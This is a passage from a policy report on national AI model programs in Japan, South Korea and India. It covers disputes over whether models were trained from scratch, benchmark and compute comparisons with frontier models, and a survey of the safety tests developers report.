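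Even so, controlled release would let Japan comply with an international agreement more easily than South Korea can with the models its teams published in July. Japan could refuse to distribute a new model, or limit it to a few users, without changing the terms of an existing open release. It would still have trouble recovering copies once hundreds of companies had them.

### Why one company, and what could go wrong

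Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, who came from SoftBank, argues that Japan needs its own model to keep its factories running. He told an interviewer that a production line controlled by a foreign AI could stop if a change in another country's laws cut off access. In *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (Stan, 2026), Tamba describes the company as Japan's last chance to matter in the next wave of AI.

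These are reasons to have a domestic model, but a government could also pay several companies to build one. The stronger argument for a single company is that experienced developers and chips are scarce. Few people in Japan have built a foundation model from scratch, and IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that Noetra brings the leaders of two such efforts, Sarashina and PLaMo, into the same project. A single company can also use all the chips for one large training run, whereas South Korea's competition split its chips among several teams.

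Robotics is another reason, because robot developers need data that is rare on the web, such as measurements of friction, heat and touch. Japanese manufacturers have collected much of it, but each company's records cover only its own machines. METI is using its older program, GENIAC, to help supply this data. Companies that receive GENIAC grants for building datasets must offer those datasets to Noetra, though they may first anonymise the data or set conditions on access. Developers of robot models must also pass on what they learn.

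Getting the investors to share their own data is harder. IDC points out that factory data is confidential and sets each company apart from its competitors, several of which are also investors. Before sharing it, they will want to know where Noetra stores it and who can see it. They may then each ask for a model that suits their own products, and Noetra could end up with one that is "optimal for no one". IDC considers this a bigger risk than a lack of technical skill.

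Noetra also depends on Nvidia for its main cluster. Owning the machines would protect Japan from a supplier switching them off, but Japan would still need Nvidia for replacements and expansion. Nvidia also offers competing models. In the week of Noetra's launch, the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to build on Nvidia's open Cosmos and GR00T models. All three are on Noetra's list of participating companies.

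By fiscal 2030, METI wants at least 80% of the state-supported companies working on physical AI to use Noetra's model. A company counts as a user if it builds a model on Noetra's or trains one with synthetic data from Noetra's model. A robot maker could therefore base its product on Nvidia's weights, train it further on some of that synthetic data and still count towards the 80%.

The late cluster is a more immediate problem. By June 2028 the project will be almost halfway through its five years, and developers elsewhere will have had two more years to improve the open models that Noetra first has to match. Renting more computing in the meantime would help, but Noetra has not said how much it will have. The delay matters less for robots, because the team can spend those two years collecting data and training staff.

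SoftBank Corp. may have a conflict of interest because its parent, SoftBank Group, has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, which could lose Japanese customers to a strong domestic model. Noetra's focus on robots reduces its overlap with OpenAI, and NEDO's reviews would make it hard for one shareholder to hold the project back unnoticed. SoftBank could still influence Noetra's priorities less visibly, for instance by steering it away from general office work, where OpenAI earns money.

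### Sakana's private alternative

Japan would still have other developers if Noetra failed. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, is developing a foundation model called Sawara for factories, government offices and defence. Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* that training was due to begin in November 2026. Sakana plans to release a small version in early 2027 and a larger one later. It has not disclosed the model's size, design or test results.

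Sawara would be the first model Sakana has pre-trained itself. The company's Fugu service coordinates models from other developers, and its Namazu model is fine-tuned from open-weight models by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, complains that such open models tend to reflect their creators' views and may refuse questions about Japanese politics. He acknowledges that a domestic foundation model will not end Japan's reliance on foreign AI.

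Sakana is designing the small version to run on-premises, on machines in customers' own buildings. The company signed a research contract with the defence ministry in July, and Ha says government agencies often want to keep a model on site, audit its training data and adapt it. Unlike the developer of an open model, Sakana can choose who gets a copy and set the terms by contract.

An international ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would therefore not affect this business. Sakana could keep supplying Japan's defence ministry with stronger versions of Sawara, and only a limit on training or private transfers would stop it.

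## How much of each model was built at home

Every national model depends partly on foreign work. Even developers who train from scratch buy American chips, follow published designs and run open-source software written abroad. How much this matters depends on what would happen if the supplier stopped, which differs a lot between parts of a model.

### Six layers of dependence

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail the first model entered by Upstage, one of the three teams left in South Korea's competition. Solar Open has 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and handles only text.

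| Layer | What Upstage used | If the foreign supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs | Existing chips would still run, but larger models would need more |
| Software | PyTorch and TorchTitan, both open source | Existing copies would still work, but Upstage would have to maintain them |
| Architecture | A design close to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI | No effect, since the designs are public |
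| Starting weights | Random numbers | No effect |
| Components | Its own tokenizer | No effect |
| Training data | 19.7 trillion tokens, of which Upstage's Solar Pro 2 and other open models wrote 4.5 trillion | Old models could still write data, but no better ones would arrive |

Upstage stayed close to proven designs because it had only about three months for pre-training and could not risk a failed run. Soket AI did much the same in India with its model EKA-1. Other researchers had already published the model's main parts, and Soket describes its own contribution as combining them and tuning the combination.

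Foreign software is also fairly safe to rely on, though it needs upkeep. Upstage began using B200s so soon after their release that some programs did not yet support them, and its engineers had to patch one by hand. Later versions of PyTorch fixed several of the problems. A team without access to such updates would have to fix more of these problems itself.

Chips are much harder to replace. Kan and colleagues judge that the Korean designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI still trail Nvidia in software and in the scale at which customers use their chips. Upstage's next model needed more Nvidia computing, about two million GPU-hours on B200s, according to Upstage's model card, *Solar Open 2 250B*.

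Starting weights taken from another model already contain most of the new model's knowledge. For this reason, the Korean competition required teams to start from random weights, and an accusation that Upstage had not done so was serious.

### The charge against Solar Open

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, a model of almost the same size. Sionic had also entered the competition but had not reached the final round, according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

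Ko's evidence was that some of the two models' normalisation weights were 96.8% similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Each layer has one weight per channel of the network, which scales that channel up or down. These weights usually start at 1, and most remain positive and fairly close to one another after training.

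The 96.8% was a cosine similarity, which treats each list of weights as an arrow and is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction or 0 if they are at right angles. Two lists whose numbers are all positive and similar in size will score close to 1 even if their patterns differ.

Suppose two unrelated models have only four normalisation weights each:

- Model A: 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8
- Model B: 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0

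The cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the weights in matching positions, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The sum is 0.80 + 0.64 + 1.00 + 0.80 = 3.24. Each arrow has a length of √3.28, so the similarity is 3.24 ÷ 3.28, or 0.99. Yet knowing whether a weight is high or low in model A doesn't help predict whether it is high or low in model B.

The Pearson correlation avoids this problem by first subtracting each list's average, here 0.9. Model A's list becomes +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, and model B's becomes −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1. The products in matching positions add up to zero, so the correlation is zero.

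More generally, if both lists have average *m* and standard deviation *s*, and their Pearson correlation is *r*, the cosine similarity is (*m*² + *r* *s*²) ÷ (*m*² + *s*²). With an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it ranges only from 0.976 for exactly opposite patterns (*r* = −1) to 1 for identical ones (*r* = 1).

Sionic later published a correction, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which used both measures and added two other models for comparison. One was INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air. The other was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no known connection to either model. For each pair, Sionic looked most closely at the layer with the highest cosine similarity:

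| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Solar Open was no closer to GLM than Microsoft's model was, as measured by cosine similarity. Sionic also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case someone had added or removed layers. The average similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions, a much smaller gap than a copied model should have shown.

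This invalidated Ko's evidence, but it did not prove that Upstage had trained the model from scratch. Someone could hide a copy by reordering a model's channels consistently throughout the network. The model would give the same answers, but the correlation would fall to about zero. Sionic therefore recommends broader methods, such as HuRef and REEF. HuRef uses the overall direction of a model's weights, which changes little during fine-tuning. REEF compares the internal representations of two models.

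### What Upstage showed in public

Upstage responded on 2 January with a briefing in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, pointed out that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model and said the other 99.9996% was completely different, according to Digital Today. A comparison of so few weights cannot settle where the rest came from, and Upstage's training records were better evidence of that.

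Kim showed logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to KoreaTechDesk, the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, started high and fell gradually, while scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose steadily. A model trained from scratch should show this pattern. Its initial weights are random, so its predictions are nearly random across the 196,608 tokens in its vocabulary, and its loss should start near the natural logarithm of that number, about 12.2. A model that started with GLM's weights would normally have a much lower initial loss. If Upstage had swapped the tokenizer, the loss might still have started high, but it would have fallen unusually fast.

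Checkpoints are harder to fake than a chart because other people can run them and measure the loss. Outsiders can also check whether the developer had enough computing power. Upstage reports a top training speed of 7,200 tokens per second, which must mean per GPU. At that speed, 480 GPUs would need 66 days to process 19.7 trillion tokens. Upstage reached that speed only after a series of improvements, so its three-month schedule is plausible.

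The tokenizer was weaker evidence. Kim said Solar Open shared about 80,000 of its roughly 196,000 tokens with GLM, or 41%, whereas related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. But those 80,000 tokens are 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary, and developers who adapt a model often change its tokenizer. Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, expanded the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens when it built RakutenAI-7B on a Mistral model, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page. If Rakuten kept all the original tokens, they would make up 67% of the new vocabulary, which is below Kim's 70% even though the model is openly an adaptation.

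Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the accusation before checking it further. One smaller complaint had some basis, because Upstage had reused open-source code in the software for running Solar Open. Upstage updated the licence notice to credit the source properly. According to the report on MEXC, some of this code came from Zhipu. Reusing it did not affect where the model's weights came from.

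### Why Naver failed

Naver Cloud, another finalist, used an image encoder in its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think that closely matched one from Alibaba's Qwen on the same statistical tests, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. Naver did not dispute this. The model's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), names Qwen2.5-VL as the source of the encoder's design and says Naver continued to train the encoder on Korean images.

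Naver argued that the language model was the brain and the encoder only an "optic nerve" that Naver could replace with its own technology. Critics replied that an encoder also helps to interpret an image by picking out what matters. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder accounted for about 12% of the model's parameters, which would be almost 4 billion. That seems too high, because the encoder Naver later built has only 637 million.

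The ministry's call for proposals required models to be developed domestically "from design to pre-training" and to have no licensing problems with other companies' models. A week before the decision, an official said the ministry had no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed.

On 15 January the ministry set out three tests, The Korea Times reported. The technical test required a team to train the whole model from scratch with its own architecture, data and methods, though it could use open-source tools. The policy test required the model to be free of outside licensing constraints. The ethical test required the team to be transparent and comply with open-source licences. Naver failed the technical test because of the encoder.

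The ministry also wanted models to be free from external control, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*, and some in the industry worried that Alibaba might change Qwen's licence. This risk is small for a model already in use, because a developer cannot normally withdraw an open-source licence from a version it has released, but it could refuse to license the next version on the same terms.

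Naver later built the replacement it had promised. NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026), published in June, describes training a new image encoder from random weights for a 4-billion-parameter model aimed partly at military users. The model beat Naver's earlier 8-billion-parameter one on all the benchmarks in the comparison. Naver had also changed the rest of the training, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

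### Rakuten's DeepSeek-sized model

Japan had a similar dispute in March 2026. Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, developed with support from the government's GENIAC program, and called it the country's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). The Rakuten model card credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model.

Within a day, developers noticed that the configuration file, which tells software how to assemble the model, gave the model type as "deepseek_v3", the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reported. The dimensions in the file, including 61 layers and a width of 7,168, matched those of DeepSeek V3, as did the total of 671 billion parameters.

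Rakuten very probably started from DeepSeek's weights. The matching dimensions prove only that the models share a design, and another company could train new weights for that design. But Rakuten described its work as building on open-source models and has not said that it trained this one from random weights. KOCPC also reported that the release left out DeepSeek's MIT licence, and that Rakuten added a notice file later. The MIT licence allows commercial use and modification but requires anyone who passes on a copy to include its copyright notice. Anyone with enough storage could check where the weights came from by comparing the two published models directly, as Sionic did with GLM and INTELLECT-3.

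Rakuten's adaptation may still be useful to Japanese companies, and DeepSeek's licence allowed Rakuten to build on its model. The problem was the label, because a government that counted this as a 671-billion-parameter Japanese model would greatly overestimate what the country's developers had shown they could train. By contrast, Rakuten had been open about building its earlier, much smaller model on one from Mistral.

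### Which builders could continue alone

For an agreement to limit advanced AI, the ability to train models from scratch matters more than how much of a particular model was built at home. A program that only adapts foreign weights does not add to the number of independent developers, because it would soon stop making large improvements if the companies that release those weights stopped publishing new ones. A team that can do its own pre-training could keep advancing as long as it had chips, data and money.

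By this standard, Naver was still an independent builder when the ministry disqualified it. It had trained the language model itself, using 6 trillion tokens in the first stage alone, and would still have had a working text model without the Qwen encoder. Rakuten AI 3.0 doesn't show whether Rakuten could build a model independently.

Companies can also change their approach. Upstage built its SOLAR-10.7B of December 2023 on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* page, but less than two years later it was training a model ten times that size from scratch. Naver has moved the other way. In July 2026, a month after describing its new encoder, it said it was developing HyperCLOVA X models based on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra (NAVER, 2026). Nvidia is investing $1 billion in Naver's data centre under the same set of agreements, so the partnership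 may have influenced the choice as much as the model did. Naver could probably return to its own pre-training if Nvidia stopped releasing open models, but it would lose expertise if it waited too long.

Developers that train models from scratch and publish the weights also help programs that only adapt existing models. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez notes that new from-scratch models would give these programs more to fine-tune. If American and Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, models from one capable Korean or Swiss developer could allow many other national programs to continue.

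Distillation makes it harder to distinguish adapting a model from training one from scratch. A developer can start with random weights and still draw heavily on a foreign model by training on text that model wrote. Comparing the weights would show no link, and the training logs would look normal. Almost a quarter of Solar Open's pre-training data was synthetic, and in one late phase the share was 64%. Upstage doesn't say how much of it came from its own Solar Pro 2 and how much from other companies' open models. Upstage also used answers from GLM-4.5-Air and a Qwen model to train a program that rates question difficulty, so GLM did make a small contribution to Solar Open, although Ko was wrong about the weights.

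Text generated by foreign models may have saved Upstage a lot of computing. On a few standard English tests, Solar Open matched the base version of GLM-4.5 after about 11 trillion tokens, less than half the 23 trillion Zhipu used. In Korean, it took nearly 18 trillion. Upstage credits its synthetic data and the order of the training material, but did not test how much each contributed. To the extent that foreign models generated the data, some of the efficiency came from other developers' work.

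A builder like Upstage would therefore lose much less than Rakuten would if foreign releases stopped. It could keep generating data with its own models and the foreign ones it had already downloaded. Its progress would probably slow as those models aged, unless it could train better ones.

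## How close the models come to the frontier

South Korea's Motif 3, the highest-scoring model from the national programs in Asia, was roughly a year behind the best American models when it came out in July 2026. India's models are probably about two years behind, and Japan's national company has not released one yet. The models released so far used far less training compute than the leading American models. This could change quickly, because the clusters that South Korea and Japan plan to build could perform more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, in weeks or months of training.

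### Two ways to score a model

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which counted toward the marks in South Korea's competition, is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. Version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. In the main office test, a model gets the files of a simulated business project and up to 500 steps to produce the documents a client has asked for. Other AI models then grade the documents. The general part includes 3,000 factual questions and gives credit both for right answers and for not making up wrong ones.

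The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so old and new models can be compared on one scale even if they haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 scores 129, GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 scores 161. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

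Artificial Analysis often replaces its tests with harder ones, so scores from different versions are not comparable. LG's first competition model, K-EXAONE, scored 32 in January, according to The Korea Times (2026). Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* gives it 22 under version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* estimates its score at 14 under version 4.3.2. Many models also lack scores under new versions. At the start of November, only 15 of the 110 model designs in Raschka's (2026) gallery had a score under version 5.0. The best date for a comparison is therefore August 2026, when Artificial Analysis had scored the Korean models and their main rivals on the same version.

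### The August comparison

| Model | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | Closed | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Release planned in July | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | Open | 52 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | Open | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | Closed | 42 |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | Open | 37 |

Kimi K3's score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) in July, just before an update that raised scores slightly. The others are from August.

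Motif 3 was 16 points behind Claude Opus 5. Kan and colleagues say a gap of more than 10 points on this index has almost always meant a step change in capability, such as the one between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Meeting the 95% target of South Korea's competition would have required a score above 57, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

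Motif 3 compares better with other models that anyone can download. It scored higher than Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Kan and colleagues call the two best American open models at the time, but it trailed several Chinese models, including Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 27B. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point below the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Qwen 3.8 27B has less than a tenth of Motif 3's total parameters, so it fits on much cheaper hardware.

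Artificial Analysis said in August that South Korea was clearly third, behind the United States and China, according to Kim (2026), in *AAII*. South Korea's rank reflects its having several competitive models, as Money Today (2026) points out, and gives little indication of how far it trails the top two.

The science ministry also said the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first round, Lee reported. This is true of Motif 3, but less clearly true of the models that the three remaining teams entered. In January K-EXAONE, then the best Korean model on the index, had 63% of the leader GPT-5.2's score. In August Motif 3 had 75% of Claude Opus 5's score, while Solar Open 2, the best of those three entries, had 59%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the tests changed between January and August.

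In August, Upstage released Solar Pro 4, a proprietary model that scored five points higher than the company's open model, Solar Open 2.

By November, the French model Mistral Large 4 had probably overtaken Motif 3. Under version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gave Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 and Qwen 3.8 27B a score of 20. Motif 3 had scored lower than that Qwen model in August, so it would probably score below 26 on the new tests. K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, scored 18. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

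### The gap in months

Researchers estimate how many months a model is behind the frontier by finding when the leading model first had the same score. Microsoft used this method in late 2025 with data from Artificial Analysis and estimated that LG's EXAONE 4.0 was less than six months behind, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS*. Microsoft used only seven benchmarks, and some of them, such as the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, no longer distinguish strong models well.

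Motif 3 was probably at least eight months behind the frontier when it came out. Its Artificial Analysis score can't be compared directly with those of the leading 2025 models, which were tested on earlier versions of that index, but GLM-5.2 has a score on both the current version and the ECI. In August, GLM-5.2 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, higher than Motif 3, and its ECI score is 152.7. The frontier reached that ECI level in November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4, eight months before Motif 3 came out.

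Claude Fable 5 also appears on both indexes, scoring 62 on the Artificial Analysis index and 161.0 on the ECI. A straight line through the two models' scores gives Motif 3 an ECI of about 147, the level of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. That would put it 15 months behind the frontier.

Another method gives a smaller gap. GPT-5.2 scored 51 in January, under the older tests. The change to version 4.1.1 lowered K-EXAONE's score by 10 points. If GPT-5.2's score fell by the same amount, it would have been about 41 in August. Motif 3 would then have been ahead of the best model of December 2025, which would make its lag less than seven months.

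A reasonable estimate is that Motif 3 is a year behind the frontier, give or take several months, which puts it close to the one-year cutoff for a frontier-adjacent model. The remaining teams' competition entries are further back. Solar Open 2 scores 10 points below Motif 3, a gap of about eight more months at the frontier's recent pace.

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier. Their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, not four, so even well-measured gaps convert only roughly into months.

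### India, Japan and the developers' own tests

Artificial Analysis' November comparison of open-weight models includes none from India or Japan. The evidence on India's models comes mostly from their developers. Sarvam AI claims on its model card that Sarvam-105B stays "within a narrow margin of frontier models" on reasoning and agent tests. Soket AI's comparison is more useful because it shows EKA-1's results beside those of seven named rivals.

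EKA-1 did better than Qwen 3.8 27B on 3 of the 11 tests in Soket's main comparison, two of them in coding and one in reading Indian languages. Qwen did better on the other 8, including general knowledge (91.9% to 80.5%) and following instructions (92.4% to 72.6%). The two models are about the same size, but EKA-1 uses about a seventh of its weights for each token, while Qwen uses all of them.

EKA-1's closest match is gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in August 2025; each scored higher on about half the tests. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b, released the same day, has an ECI score of 140.6, between the scores of o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). EKA-1 is therefore probably at least two years behind the frontier. Soket has not finished reinforcement learning, which should improve the model, particularly in mathematics and following instructions.

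Japan offers even less to compare. Noetra's first target is to match existing open models, so even if it succeeds, it will start behind the leading open-weight developers. Rakuten AI 3.0 is not evidence of Japan's ability to build models either, since its weights very probably came from DeepSeek.

Developers choose which tests and rivals to show, and their choices can make a large difference. LG reported an average of 72 for K-EXAONE on the 13 tests of the competition's first round, while Artificial Analysis gave the same model 32 on its harder set. The only closed rivals in the model card for Upstage's Solar Open 2 are Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which are Anthropic's and OpenAI's small, cheap models.

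### What the indexes miss

The Artificial Analysis index tests models mainly in English, while national programs usually want a model that works well in their own language. Upstage's results suggest that the test language affects how models compare. Solar Open 2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three of 16 English tests and tied on one. It won five of nine Korean tests, although Upstage wrote two of those five. Artificial Analysis tests Korean, Japanese, Hindi and other languages separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions each, and leaves the results out of the main index.

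A weak general model can also be good at one job. The canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus for translation, and according to CNAS it translates better than Meta's Llama Scout. The indexes will be even less useful for judging Japan's project, which is meant to control robots.

A model can also score higher by attempting fewer questions. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) reports that Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, up from 14 for its predecessor. It answered 19% of the factual questions correctly, the same as before, but its result on them improved because it attempted only 41%, down from 92%, and so made up far fewer answers. The new model was also much better at agent tasks.

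The current index's most important omission for an international agreement is dangerous skills. None of its nine tests focuses on breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens. A model could be a year behind the frontier overall but less far behind in one of these fields, especially if someone fine-tuned it for that field.

### Training compute so far

Training compute gives a check that does not depend on the choice of tests. A common approximation is

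C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every active weight takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights.

For EKA-1, this gives 6 × 3.6 billion × 6.5 trillion, or about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is about 1/700 of the 10²⁶ line. Soket's cluster took about 37 days to complete the final run and would need about 72 years to reach that line at the same speed.

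| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 (India) | 3.6 billion | 6.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 710 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B (Japan) | 3 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 470 |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 135 |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 93 |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 50 |
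| Apertus 1.5 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 14 |

These figures cover only pre-training. Senate Bill 53 also counts the computing used for reinforcement learning and other later training, but that would have to be many times the pre-training amount to bring any of these models near the bill's threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4 Pro. Its more speculative estimates are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Solar Open 2 used about a sixtieth of GPT-5's compute.

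More compute does not always produce a better model. Apertus used almost three-quarters as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro but is much weaker, and its developers left out data that others use. Grok 4 used several times as much as GPT-5 but has a lower ECI score. Compute shows the scale of training a country has managed, but it is a poor way to rank models of similar size.

### When the planned clusters could reach 10²⁶

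South Korea plans to buy 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for its frontier program. Noetra plans to start operating a cluster of about 27,500 Rubin GPUs in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*.

Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. No training run reaches these speeds, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A run's utilisation is the share of the rated speed that it achieves.

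At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, each GPU would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. South Korea's 10,000 GPUs would together perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ per second and take about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

| Assumption | South Korea, 10,000 GPUs | Japan, 27,500 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation | 22 days | 8 days |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation | 96 days | 35 days |
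| 16-bit arithmetic, 5% utilisation | 19 months | 7 months |

The 5% case is based on past training runs. Soket's 794,000 GPU-hours imply a utilisation of about 5% for EKA-1's final run, and Upstage's 2 million GPU-hours imply about 7% for Solar Open 2. Models with many small experts are hard to train efficiently, and Upstage's total may include work other than the main run. Upstage's best speed on its earlier Solar Open was about 23% of the chips' rated speed, so 30% is ambitious but achievable for a good team.

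All these times assume that one team uses the whole cluster for one run. South Korea may divide its chips among several recipients, and any developer needs part of its cluster for experiments.

Data could be a bigger obstacle than chips. A model with 104 billion active parameters, as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in pre-training. That is more than four times what Alibaba used for Qwen3, and South Korea's data budget should buy only about one trillion. A team could reach 10²⁶ with less new data by making the model larger, repeating data, generating synthetic data or putting much of the compute into reinforcement learning. The clusters make this possible, but a team might decide that a smaller run is better value.

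Passing 10²⁶ would still leave both countries behind the leading labs. If Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI used five times that amount to train it, about three years before Noetra's cluster is due to open. Noetra would need 40 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or 175 in 16-bit, to match that run. Its data centre will have 140 megawatts of capacity, while Thinking Machines, an American start-up outside the leading group, has signed a deal with Nvidia for more than a gigawatt, according to Kan and colleagues.

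South Korea could go much further if its developers could use the data centres that private companies are building there. Kan and colleagues report plans for 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, including 2 gigawatts of Rubin chips for SK Group. At Noetra's ratio of power to chips, 2 gigawatts would run about 390,000 GPUs, almost 40 times as many as the government plans to buy. Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic or OpenAI to buy much of the data centres' capacity, but think South Korea could redirect some of it to its own models if necessary.

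### Far behind, but on a falling price

CNAS judged that national models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier" using data from before the Korean teams published their newest models. That judgement is too strong for Motif 3 if "far behind" means several years, but it fits most of the other models. Even Motif 3 added little to what people could already get, because in August they could download a stronger Chinese model.

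Kan and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from Motif 3. They say any major country could afford its computing, which cost roughly $15 million. That figure leaves out salaries and the earlier research that Motif could use for free. The model is also about a year behind the leaders, so the figure does not show that a small team could catch up with them for a similar sum.

This fits a wider pattern in which reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro has almost the same ECI score as GPT-5 (149.7 and 150.0), and Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. Some of the saving may come from learning from stronger models' outputs, which the developer of the strongest model cannot do.

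South Korea's 10,000 GPUs could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's in about nine days, at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Each surviving Korean team already has 1,000 B200s, which could do it in about seven months at Upstage's best training speed. The teams now have enough computing power for such a run, but they would also need DeepSeek's skill and data to get the same result.

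An agreement covering only training runs above 10²⁶ operations could therefore leave these governments out for now and miss models as capable as GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro used less than a tenth of that amount. An agreement to keep models above a fixed level of ability from becoming available would have to cover more developers each year, even if none of them caught up with the American labs.

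## What safety tests of the released models show

South Korean and Indian developers publish much more about what their models can do than about the harm those models could cause. LG and SK Telecom test whether their models refuse harmful requests, mostly with tests they wrote themselves. The main documents for six models from the two countries report no test of how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also report no test of whether the model behaves safely as an agent.

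Two of the documents are full technical reports, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Three are model cards: LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8* and Upstage's card for Solar Open 2. The sixth is Soket AI's report on EKA-1. Model cards are short, so a test missing from one is weaker evidence that nobody ran it than a test missing from a full report.

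| Model | Document | Tests of harmful answers | Biology or cyber capability | Safety as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | Technical report | WildJailbreak: 89.9; KGC-Safety: 96.1 (higher is safer) | None | None |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | Model card | KGC-Safety: 99.8; ROK-FORTRESS: 89.5 (higher is safer) | None | None |
| A.X K2 | Technical report, main text | 224 in-house attacks: 12.1% succeeded without reasoning, 33.9% with it (lower is safer) | None | None |
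| Solar Open 2 | Model card | None | None | None |
| Sarvam-105B | Model card | None | None | None |
| EKA-1 | Technical report | Promised after further training | None yet | None yet |

### The developers' own tests

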